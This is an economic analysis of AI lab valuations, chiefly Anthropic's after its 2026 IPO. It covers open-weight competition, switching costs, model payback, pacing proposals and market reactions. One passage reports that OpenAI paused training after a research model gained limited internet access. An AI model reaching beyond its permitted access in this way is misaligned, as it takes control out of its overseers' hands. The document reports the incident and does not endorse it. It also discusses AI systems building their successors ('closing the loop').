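A simpler objection is that several technology companies are worth trillions of dollars without having built anything like general AI. A lab could join them by using roughly today's models to take over much of the technology sector, so it could justify its valuation with little further progress. This objection dates from when investors valued the labs at hundreds of billions of dollars, and it could have supported valuations perhaps four times as high.

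The objection was strong at those prices. On the worked example's assumptions (a 12% yearly return, a 25% margin and a final price of 25 times earnings), Anthropic's September 2025 valuation of $183 billion would require about $91 billion of revenue after ten years, and its run rate is already $80 billion as of October. The February 2026 valuation of $380 billion would require about $190 billion, or growth of 9% a year from that run rate. But Anthropic reached its present revenue with much better models than it had in September 2025, so this doesn't prove that the older ones would have been enough.

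The objection is much weaker at today's valuations. Anthropic's fully diluted value of $2.2 trillion is nearly six times its February valuation and twelve times its September 2025 valuation. To justify that value, Anthropic would need yearly profits of about $273 billion, 50% more than Nvidia now earns.

The required revenue is just as hard to reach. New Constructs' figure of $3.6 trillion was 1.4 times the combined revenue of seven companies, which 吕 lists as Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle. Those seven therefore sell about $2.6 trillion a year, including Apple's phones and Amazon's retail sales. Anthropic and OpenAI would together need to sell two thirds of that. Taking over a good part of the technology sector would no longer be enough unless the sector also grew a great deal by doing work that people outside it do now.

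### How much room existing models have left

Customers could afford to spend more. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses in the third quarter. If they spent eight times as much, it would still be less than 0.8% of those expenses.

Most customers also spend very little. By Sacra's figures, about 11,900 customers accounted for 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers made up the rest, averaging about $230 each. Rijo reports that even inside large companies, people who don't write code average under $75 a month on Claude's enterprise plan.

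Getting more people to use Claude this lightly would not bring in enough revenue, so each user would have to give Claude far more work. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra. If each of them spent $75 a month, Deloitte would pay about $420 million a year, and Anthropic would need about 1,500 such customers to reach the $646 billion of revenue in the worked example.

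Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much as they did then. The company had revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If the 900% applies to all of it, those customers now supply about three quarters of sales, and most of the growth came from their increased use.

This is the best evidence for growth without new customers, but the models improved enormously during the same year, so it isn't evidence for growth without new models. Lorica also points out that many of these customers started from small amounts, and a customer can go from a trial to a full rollout only once. This growth shows signs of slowing. PitchBook reported in June that the number of companies paying more than $1 million a year had doubled in two months, from roughly 500 to more than 1,000. It took about four more months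 to approach 2,000.

Low spending could mean that companies have not yet started using the models, or that they tried them and found little worth paying for. Anthropic has some evidence for the first explanation. Its office agent Cowork, released as a preview in January 2026, spread faster than its coding agent Claude Code had at the same age, according to the filing. Evidence for the second comes from the consulting firm Bain, which surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

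AI labs can probably increase revenue from some companies with existing models, but need better models to increase it from others. Companies that haven't tried the models could greatly increase their use even if the models don't improve. Those that tried them and were disappointed may need better models, though some may only need to reorganise their work or pay less.

### Which customers would keep growing in a standstill

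If no lab released a more capable model from now on and prices stayed the same, software developers' use would probably level off first, because they already use the models most. It might still rise for a year or two as coding agents spread from the most enthusiastic teams to the rest, and as companies build software that was previously too expensive.

Large companies outside the software industry would probably take longer, perhaps three to five years, because they have to connect a model to their own systems, check its work and reorganise departments around it. Sacra gives the example of PwC, which reportedly cut an underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, and other firms could copy that with the models they have. If models stopped improving, companies would have one less reason to wait, because the next release could no longer make their work obsolete. But some companies are paying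 for trials now in the hope that later models will do the job properly, and they would give up.

Consumers would add less, because OpenAI already has so many users that its growth would have to come mostly from advertising and from persuading free users to pay. Scientific research is a promising use but does not yet bring in much money. According to Sacra, Anthropic ran about 950 agents for 21 hours in September to search biological databases, and they used 210 million tokens. At Fable's list prices, those tokens would have cost a customer between $2,100 and $10,500.

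To estimate roughly what this growth might be worth for Anthropic, suppose that customers who pay at least $100,000 a year increase their spending fivefold over five years, everyone else triples theirs, and growth then stops. Revenue would rise from $80 billion to about $360 billion, or 35% a year. If Anthropic had a 25% margin and were valued at 15 times earnings at the end of the five years, because buyers no longer expected growth, an investor who wants a 12% annual return could pay about $760 billion today. Anthropic's cash would add roughly $210 billion after the share offering.

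Such a company would be worth less than half of the $2.2 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic in early December. The fivefold increase is only a guess, but even if large customers spent ten times as much, the business would be worth only about $1.4 trillion. To justify $2.2 trillion without counting the cash, revenue would have to reach about $1 trillion within five years, 13 times its present level.

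The margin could change this result more than the exact pace of adoption. If models stopped improving, Anthropic could stop most of its development spending, and at a 40% margin even the fivefold case would be worth about $1.2 trillion. But it could keep that margin only if rivals with equally good models did not force its prices down.

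## Whether profits need a lead over cheaper models

Rivals can force a lab to cut its prices only if customers consider the rivals' models good enough. The price a lab can charge therefore depends on how far ahead its best model is and how hard it would be for customers to switch.

### Why prices fall towards serving cost

Suppose two labs have equally good models, and each spends $2 on serving a million tokens. If one charges $10, the other can charge $9 and take its customers. The first lab then has reason to charge $8, and the undercutting continues until both charge barely more than $2. Below $2, they would lose money on every request. Training costs don't affect this price, because the labs have already spent that money. Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox, because two competitors are enough to eliminate the profit.

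Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that selling access to models comes unusually close to meeting these conditions. At least three labs have stayed at the frontier with similar models and similar costs. Customers can compare the models on hundreds of public tests, and routing software lets them switch providers easily. They compare AI with earlier industries that built expensive infrastructure. Telecom companies expanded their capacity 186,000-fold in seven years in the late 1990s, then prices crashed and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4% of their revenue as profit.

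Narayanan and Kapur also calculate that labs couldn't make up for thin margins with volume. At a net margin of 5%, recovering an investment of $4 to $8 trillion over five years would take $16 to $32 trillion of revenue a year. This overstates the revenue needed, because net margin already deducts the cost of equipment as it wears out. But the basic point holds, since a small margin on a very large business can still be a poor return on the investment.

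A lab with a better model can charge its rival's price plus whatever the difference is worth to the customer. The coding job that costs $30 on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 would cost $9 on a model at 30% of the price, if both used the same number of tokens. A company whose engineers cost $100 an hour should pay the extra $21 if Fable saves them at least 13 minutes of corrections. It could easily save that much on difficult software. A summary of a customer's phone call may need no corrections with either model, in which case the cheaper one is the better buy.

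### How far behind the cheaper models are

The cheapest rivals are mostly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Cloud companies can usually serve such a model without paying to train it, so competition between them keeps its price fairly close to the cost of serving it.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

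The lag is longer for some skills. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. In the summer, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a lag of about seven months on a test of following furniture assembly from images. Benchmarks may also understate the lag, because the developers who are behind know which public tests buyers will look at. Four months is a reasonable average, but the cheaper models may be further behind for customers with unusual or demanding work.

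Customers who accept that lag pay much less. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on another combined index, at 60% of the price. One open model was two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30% of its price. These are prices per token, so customers save less if a model needs more tokens or more attempts to do the same job.

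How much a lag of a few months matters also depends on how fast models are improving. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every D months, and cheaper models are L months behind, the leading model can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, so a four-month lag makes the leader's tasks 2.2 times as long. If the doubling time rose to a year, they would be only 1.26 times as long. A general slowdown would therefore shrink the advantage that customers pay for, even if cheaper models stayed the same number of months behind.

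Rivals might also catch up. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models about 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. But METR more recently measured a doubling time of 3.6 months for the best public models, slightly shorter than the one for open models. This suggests that closed models have sped up and that the gap may not be closing.

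### The economic life of a flagship model

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen fast. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. That estimate is old, and the fastest declines had begun only recently when Epoch measured them. Even at the slowest rate, work that costs $100 this year would cost about $11 next year.

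Such falls don't necessarily hurt a lab, because it can sell a better model at the old price, but they limit how long it can profit from any one model. Brightman writes that flagship models routinely become economically obsolete within 12 months, often because the same lab has released a newer one. The old model still works, but customers no longer have a reason to pay extra for it. Brightman therefore regards development spending as a running cost of staying competitive, since it doesn't build an asset that keeps earning for years.

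Anthropic depends heavily on models less than six months old, which is consistent with models having an even shorter life, though some of those customers would have been content with an older model. The open-weight lag suggests a minimum of about four months, because customers cannot get the same capability from an open model until then. After that, the lab must rely on its next model or on customers' reluctance to switch.

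### American companies that use Chinese models

A seven-month investigation by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China found that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It also found that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. Raschka's figures for Kimi and Ergo are consistent with this.

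IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how three companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot AI.

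Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Their main cost was their own computing, so they were already getting AI for close to what it costs to serve. Payments to developers are also a poor measure of how much work has moved to open models. Cursor is a greater concern for the labs than Airbnb's summaries, because Anthropic's revenue grew from coding. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue.

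The investigation cannot show how common this is, because the chairmen chose companies they knew or suspected were using Chinese models. Anthropic's run rate also rose by 70% between late May and the end of October, when good open models were already available. Either demand was growing fast enough for both, or many customers still considered the better model worth several times the price.

Today's cheap models may become more expensive. The chairmen say that Chinese developers are running heavy losses with support from state funds, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company can keep using a model it has already downloaded, but a year later that model would be far behind the frontier.

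Washington could also restrict the use of Chinese models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include a ban on these models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The ban would protect American labs from their cheapest competitors in part of the market, though another recommendation, an American open-weight programme, would expose them to new competitors.

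### Whether slower or faster progress would remove the profit

Before Anthropic reported its first profitable quarter, thomaaaskirk, in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, argued that labs would be in trouble if progress slowed. The argument runs as follows:

1. Users can change models by changing one setting, so a lab that isn't the cheapest must be the best.
2. Rivals can train a model on the outputs of a better one, which costs a fraction of developing it from scratch.
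3. A lab can therefore stay ahead only by releasing something better before they catch up.
4. If progress slows, they have more time, and labs end up competing on price.

Anthropic might then have a profit margin closer to Walmart's 3% than to Microsoft's 43%. At 3%, the $1.3 trillion valuation in the worked example would require about $5.4 trillion in yearly revenue instead of $646 billion.

The second step could also help the labs, because if rivals improve mainly by copying, they slow down when the leader does. The chairmen found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, sometimes through fraudulent accounts. But a rival that can only copy will still reach the leader's level eventually, and that is enough to force the leader's price down.

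A lab that can serve models more cheaply than anyone else may still make a profit. A condensed version of *Unit economics vs. the singularity* says that frontier labs may have the lowest serving costs because of their size, but that they would win the market and make no profit. That is true only if a rival's costs are equally low. A lab that spends $2 per million tokens when its best rival spends $3 can charge just under $3 and keep nearly a third of its revenue, before other expenses. Larger labs may well have such an advantage, though they rent much of their computing from cloud companies that also serve rival models.

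Fast progress might remove the profit in another way. If AI becomes good enough to do nearly all AI research, each lab could use it to find better training methods and more efficient software. Labs with similar chips and data may eventually discover much the same improvements and end up with nearly identical products, so customers would have no reason to pay more for one than another. AI could then transform the economy while the companies selling it earned very little, and the profit would go to owners of whatever remained scarce, such as chips, electricity or private data.

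This argument depends on how long the convergence takes. A lab that reached such AI six months before its rivals could earn a great deal in that time, or use the AI to enter other businesses instead of selling access. Labs also collect different data from their users, which could keep their products different. So the argument is much stronger if several labs reach such AI at about the same time than if one lab is clearly first. Narayanan and Kapur consider it highly implausible that one lab will pull away, and expect the frontier to stay competitive.

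### What could keep customers from leaving

Brightman's case for durable profits doesn't require any lab to keep the best model. A large company that adopts a model connects it to its internal systems and reviews it for security and compliance, and would have to repeat much of that work to switch. The company is paying partly for reliability and a supplier it trusts, which may matter more than a few points on a benchmark. Brightman adds that the leading labs sell through the largest cloud companies, where customers already have accounts and contracts.

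In a rare public example of how long switching takes, DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, but could stop using most of the others almost immediately. Integration can therefore delay a switch, but most of DoorDash's uses weren't integrated that way. Brightman also expects switching to become easier as companies learn to manage several providers and route each task to the best or cheapest one.

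Narayanan and Kapur think labs can escape price competition by selling products and services built on their models. A coding tool or an office assistant accumulates a customer's documents, conversation history and custom procedures, which are hard to move to a rival. Employees also get used to a tool and sometimes attached to it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users complained so strongly that it brought the model back. The hardest product to leave would be a "digital worker" that works with every team and learns things about the company that nobody has written down. They give Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, as an early example.

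Anthropic's revenue breakdown doesn't show how far the company has moved in this direction. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that usage-based charges made up 83% of its revenue in 2025 and a slightly smaller share in 2026. But a lab can charge by the token both for plain access to a model and for a product that customers would find hard to replace. OpenAI has long earned most of its revenue from a product that is hard to replace in this way, ChatGPT.

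OpenAI and Anthropic would also compete with Microsoft and Google, which can add AI to office software that companies already pay for. Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge this disadvantage, and it weakens their case for these two labs in particular. Profits may well move from models to products without going to the labs.

For now, a shortage of computing capacity also protects prices. A rival that undercuts Anthropic can take only as many customers as its chips can serve, and Anthropic had to rent capacity at high prices in the third quarter. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to be temporary. If they are right, current margins are a poor guide to what labs will earn once the data centres now under construction are running.

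### Whether each model pays for itself

A lab could respond by spending less on development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued in interviews that a lab's accounts make its models look less profitable than they are. In his example, a lab spends $100 million training a model in the first year. In the second year it earns $200 million from that model and spends $1 billion on the next one. In the third year it earns $2 billion from the second model and spends $10 billion on a third. Each of the first two models earns twice what it cost, but the company reports a loss of $800 million in the second year and $8 billion in the third.

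The example leaves out the cost of serving and assumes that every model earns back its cost before the next one replaces it. In early 2026, Epoch AI tested that assumption on OpenAI's GPT-5. It estimated that GPT-5 earned less gross profit in the roughly four months before it was replaced than OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before its release. Some of that research will have helped later models, so charging all of it to GPT-5 is harsh. But the result shows how much early replacement matters, since a model that lasted a year could easily have recovered its cost.

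Anthropic's figures for 2026 look much better. Models less than six months old brought in at least $13.6 billion in the third quarter. After serving costs, that would leave $11.6 billion at the first half's gross margin of 85%, or $9.5 billion at 70%, to allow for the expensive short-notice computing. Anthropic probably spent about $9.7 billion on all its research and development in the first half, so one quarter's gross profit from these models roughly covered two quarters of development. Counting sales staff and cloud partners' fees would lengthen the payback, but the models probably did pay for themselves.

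Anthropic might not have kept that profit if it had stopped developing new models. Customers bought its existing models partly because they were among the best available, and those models would soon have fallen behind if rivals had kept developing theirs. Slower growth would also hurt the lab in Amodei's example. If its third model cost $10 billion and earned only $5 billion, the lab would lose more on it than it made on the first two together.

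### What a lab would be worth if it stopped alone

Suppose that Anthropic stopped developing new models while its rivals continued. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, an early figure slightly below the final one. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $67 billion. If 60% of this became profit without development spending, Anthropic would make about $40 billion a year. The 60% assumption is probably generous to Anthropic, because serving took 15% of revenue in the first half, which leaves 25% for tax, sales, partners' fees and all other expenses.

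If profit starts at C a year and shrinks steadily, its value today is

value = C ÷ (r + d)

where r is the yearly return investors want, here 12%, and d is the rate at which profit shrinks. If profit never falls, d is zero. If it halves every year, d is about 0.69.

| Profit after the lab stops | Value today | Share of a $1.3 trillion valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $40 billion for ever | $336 billion | 26% |
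| Halves every five years | $156 billion | 12% |
| Halves every two years | $86 billion | 7% |
| Halves every year | $50 billion | 4% |

Starting from October's run rate of $80 billion would raise each value by about a fifth. Anthropic also has roughly $210 billion in cash, four times the value of the business in the last case. The table leaves out the computing contracts that Anthropic would still have to pay for, which are far larger than its cash.

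Profit could fall even faster than in the last row. In this example, of every $100 that customers pay, $15 goes to serving, $25 to other expenses and $60 to profit. If Anthropic had to cut its prices to 60% of their present level to match open models, and sold the same amount, its profit would fall from $60 to $20. At 30% of the present level, it would lose $10 unless it also cut its other expenses. More customers might buy at lower prices, but Anthropic would earn much less on each additional job.

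Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, so a lab that stopped improving its models could face pressure from cheaper ones within about that time. Rivals at the frontier would also keep improving, and at the current rate measured by METR, they could handle tasks ten times as long after a year. Customers whose work depends on Claude might take six months or more to leave, and some never would. It therefore seems more plausible that profits would halve every one or two years than that they would last for decades, though no leading lab has stopped improving its models for long enough to test this.

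Even the most favourable row accounts for only about a quarter of a $1.3 trillion valuation. The rest must come from growth, which is unlikely for a lab whose models are falling behind. An industry-wide standstill would be much less damaging, because customers would have no better model to move to and could keep finding new uses for the ones they had. The rough estimate for that case was $760 billion, or $1.2 trillion with a higher margin. A lab's valuation therefore depends heavily on keeping up with its rivals, and less on how fast the whole industry advances.

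### Closing the loop

A lab that expects rivals to catch up can try to speed up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff's use of AI has progressed. They first wrote code by hand, then copied short pieces from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, agents would build and train the next models themselves, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop" and others call recursive self-improvement.

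This is the core plan that Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's share filing. The work has already begun. Anthropic states in the filing that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

If the plan succeeds, a lead could become easier to keep. The best model would also be the best at AI research, so the lab that had it could use it to widen the gap, particularly if it kept the model for itself. Rivals that copy released models would then be copying models well behind the one the leader used internally. A lab that stopped improving its models while others continued would also fall behind faster than the table assumes. But rivals are trying to do the same, and if they all succeed at about the same time, each will have spent a great deal to stay level with the others.

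### Slowing down together

Because stopping alone is so expensive, the labs' proposals for slowing down depend on others joining. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capability improvement so that risk prevention could keep up. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. Anthropic will admit outside evaluators without waiting for other labs, but wants the other measures to apply across the industry.

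Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation in November. It includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and limits on speed. A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

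The proposal would put a legal limit on the process that Mowshowitz identifies as Anthropic's business plan. The limit is compatible with that plan if it applies to every serious rival, since Anthropic could then develop more slowly, and spend less on development, without losing customers to a faster lab. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. This doesn't show that the proposal is wrong, and the chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX also responded favourably to the proposal. But the leader does have the most to gain from a rule that makes overtaking harder.

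How much the labs would gain depends on whether the makers of open-weight models slow down too. A delay of 60 to 90 days is half to three-quarters of a four-month lead, and 90 days is nearly all of the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind. If only American labs waited, and each wait delayed their next release by the same amount, Chinese developers could catch up within two generations of models. Amodei's September plan calls for cooperating with China on safety while keeping export controls, and those controls would make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up. If Chinese developers slowed down equally, the lead would stay the same in months but shrink in capability, and the labs would have less to charge extra for.

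OpenAI did stop briefly on its own in the autumn. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it describes pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Eleven days is less than a tenth of a four-month lead, so the pause probably cost OpenAI little in sales. A lab can evidently withstand a pause of days when something goes wrong, but a pause of several months would use up its whole lead over models that customers can download for free.

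## What market reactions show about investors' expectations

A reverse valuation shows what buyers would have to believe to justify the price. How prices move after news about AI can help show what buyers actually believe, because a price should change when the news changes their expectations.

### How an event study works

An event study compares a price change after some news with the change that would probably have happened anyway. The usual estimate uses the rest of the market:

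change due to the news = actual change − b × market change

Here b is the percentage by which the share price usually moves when the market moves by 1%. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on November 20, 2026, their second day of trading (Almazora, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell just over 3% (Slashdot, *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains*, 2026). About 5.5 percentage points of Anthropic's fall were specific to the company if b is 1, but only about 2.5 if b is 2. Analysts normally estimate b from months of past prices, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only one day before the fall.

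Until that week, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a public share price, so researchers had to look at the share prices of companies that deal with them, which are poor substitutes. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI in late 2025, when OpenAI was worth $500 billion. A 10% rise in OpenAI's value would have added $13.5 billion to that stake. That is about 0.3% of Microsoft's own value of roughly $4 trillion, and Microsoft's shares move more than that on most days.

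A model release can also affect a price in several ways at once, by raising demand for AI, reducing rivals' profit margins and changing interest rates. Prices respond only to surprises, so if a new model is exactly as good as investors expected, the price should not move, even if the whole valuation depends on such releases continuing.

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) compared the share returns of firms whose staff do a lot of work that language models could do with those of firms whose staff do little such work. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, shares in the first group returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the second. Investors apparently expected AI to benefit companies that use it, but the result is little help in judging how much profit the companies that sell it will keep.

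### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies US government bonds, whose payments don't depend on any company's profits. A bond's yield is the yearly return from holding it until it is repaid, and it falls when the bond's price rises. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

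To check whether this was chance, they replaced the real dates with random ones from the same years 5,000 times. For ten-year bonds and a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, fewer than 1% of random draws would be expected to produce so large a change. They tested many bonds, which makes a false result more likely. Corrected for this, the probability is 3.9% for the 15-day window and 13.2% for a 30-day window. A second test, which keeps the release dates and shifts the yields in time, gives 8% and 15%. The evidence is therefore fairly good for the weeks around a release and weak for longer periods.

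The releases are also close together. More than half came in 2025, including five between January 30 and February 27, and GPT-5 came out two days after Anthropic's Opus 4.1. The method can separate their effects only by assuming that every release affects yields in the same way.

Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the first group, so investors seem to have been responding to news about AI progress.

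The direction is puzzling given Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's 2023 argument that expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, and when people save less, borrowers must offer a higher return. The three concluded from the low rates of the time that investors did not expect such AI within ten years. By the same reasoning, a fall in yields after good AI news would mean that investors expected less growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the perceived yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance by 0.098 points.

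It would be strange if faster AI progress made investors expect slower growth, and long-term yields could fall for other reasons. The gains from AI may go mostly to wealthy people, who save much of their income and buy bonds with it. Growth could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, an explanation Andrews and Farboodi credit to Kung and colleagues. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields are bad news for AI optimists. A fall in long-term yields can therefore show that investors take AI seriously enough for it to affect assets outside the AI industry, but not whether they expect a boom.

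The result also depends on which releases are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models and found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around a typical open release. With open and closed releases combined, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may expect open models to affect the economy differently from closed ones, or the original pattern may be less reliable than it looks.

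None of this measures what investors think a lab will earn. Lower yields do raise a lab's value slightly, because they make distant profits worth more today. If investors required a return of 11.9% a year instead of 12%, the $1.3 trillion company in the worked example would be worth about $12 billion more with the same expected profits.

### DeepSeek, GPT-5 and a cheaper chip

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, fell 17% on January 27 and lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Shares in some companies that buy or use AI rose, including Apple, Meta and Salesforce. This suggests that investors expected AI to become cheaper and chip sales to weaken, rather than that they had lost faith in AI.

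Nvidia recovered 9% the next day, as some investors decided that cheaper models would lead to more use and so to more chip sales. The shares did not close above their earlier level until June, by which time tariffs and several earnings reports had also moved the price. The reaction is also hard to use in an event study because R1 had been public for a week before the shares fell.

OpenAI raised money in March 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, nearly twice that of the previous October, even though DeepSeek had shown that a cheap rival could get close. That should have worried OpenAI's investors even more than Nvidia's. The investors in the March round either expected OpenAI to regain its lead or thought ChatGPT's popularity mattered more than the lead did.

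GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, was the opposite case, a leading lab's flagship model that many users found disappointing. Nvidia's shares barely moved after the release. They fell 3.5% on August 19, but commentators mostly blamed an MIT report that 95% of companies' AI projects had shown no measurable return, and Sam Altman's remark that investors were overexcited. In October, OpenAI's staff sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Talks about that price had begun before the release, but buyers still paid it two months later. One disappointing model evidently did little damage to valuations while revenue was growing quickly.

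A third episode involved lower costs without a better model. Alphabet's shares rose about 3% when The Information reported that Google was planning a "frozen" chip to run its models more efficiently. Investors may well value cheaper serving, but this rise is weak evidence of that because the stock sometimes moves that much without important news.

### The share fall of autumn 2026

The autumn of 2026 is a better test, because capability and share prices moved in opposite directions for weeks.

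| Date | Shares and valuations | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | Nasdaq Composite reaches a record | |
| October 25 | Press reports that OpenAI has cut its target value to $1.25 trillion | |
| October 30 | AI shares fall sharply | Several technology companies report or forecast less investment than analysts expected |
| November 5 | Nasdaq Composite falls 5.5%, Nvidia 9.3% | Democrats had won the midterm elections two days earlier |
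| November 19 | Anthropic lists at $83 and closes at $97.17 | |
| November 20 | Anthropic falls 8.5%, and the Nasdaq ends its worst week since 2020 | Anthropic releases Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis; METR reports that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months |
| November 23 | Nasdaq 100 rises 5.8% while Anthropic falls about 4% during the day | Nvidia reinstates its chief executive, Jensen Huang |
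| November 24 | Anthropic falls as low as $76 | |
| December 2 | OpenAI is still struggling to complete its funding round | |

Shares in companies that supply data centres fell most on November 5. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reports that the chipmaker AMD fell 17.3% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, fell 9.8%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, which buy much of this data-centre equipment, fell only 2 to 4%.

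Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) gives three main reasons for the fall in tech stocks. First, investors thought the Democrats' victory could delay data centres that many voters dislike. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the new US data-centre capacity due to open in 2028. Second, investors worried about financing, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Third, they doubted that the enormous sums going into AI would earn a good return. Ted Parkhill of Incline Investment Management thought investors were starting to focus on AI's price rather than its promise.

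Higher interest rates can cause a large fall in a company's value without any change in what investors expect AI to do. In the worked example, buyers in 2036 pay 25 times earnings, which gives them 12% a year only if profits keep growing by about 8% a year. If investors wanted 13% and expected the same growth, they would pay only 20 times earnings in 2036, and would also discount that future price more heavily. The company's value today would fall 27%, from $1.3 trillion to about $950 billion, with no change in revenue.

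Interest rates were high that autumn, but the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 4.90% to 4.84% on November 5, so rates can't explain that day's market reaction. Investors must have expected lower profits or demanded more compensation for risk.

Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, interprets the fall as investors' judgment of how companies finance AI, and cites the European Central Bank's finding that most large American cloud companies were now spending more cash than they brought in. The bank warned that a debt-funded boom could end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week to November 20, even though its quarterly revenue had more than doubled to $115.8 billion. Huang's resignation earlier in the month explains part of that drop but not the fall across the market.

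### Whether progress is necessary, sufficient or neither

A natural reading of the autumn is that progress is necessary but not sufficient for high valuations. The second claim is well supported, since investors marked down AI shares because of borrowing costs, politics and doubts about returns even as models kept improving quickly.

Anthropic's first week of trading looks like an even more direct test. Its model had proved the most famous open problem in mathematics, yet within two trading days its shares were below the offer price. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) reports that on the afternoon of November 23, the first full trading day after the proof, Anthropic's shares were down 4%, while CoreWeave's were up 21% and Oracle's were up 12%.

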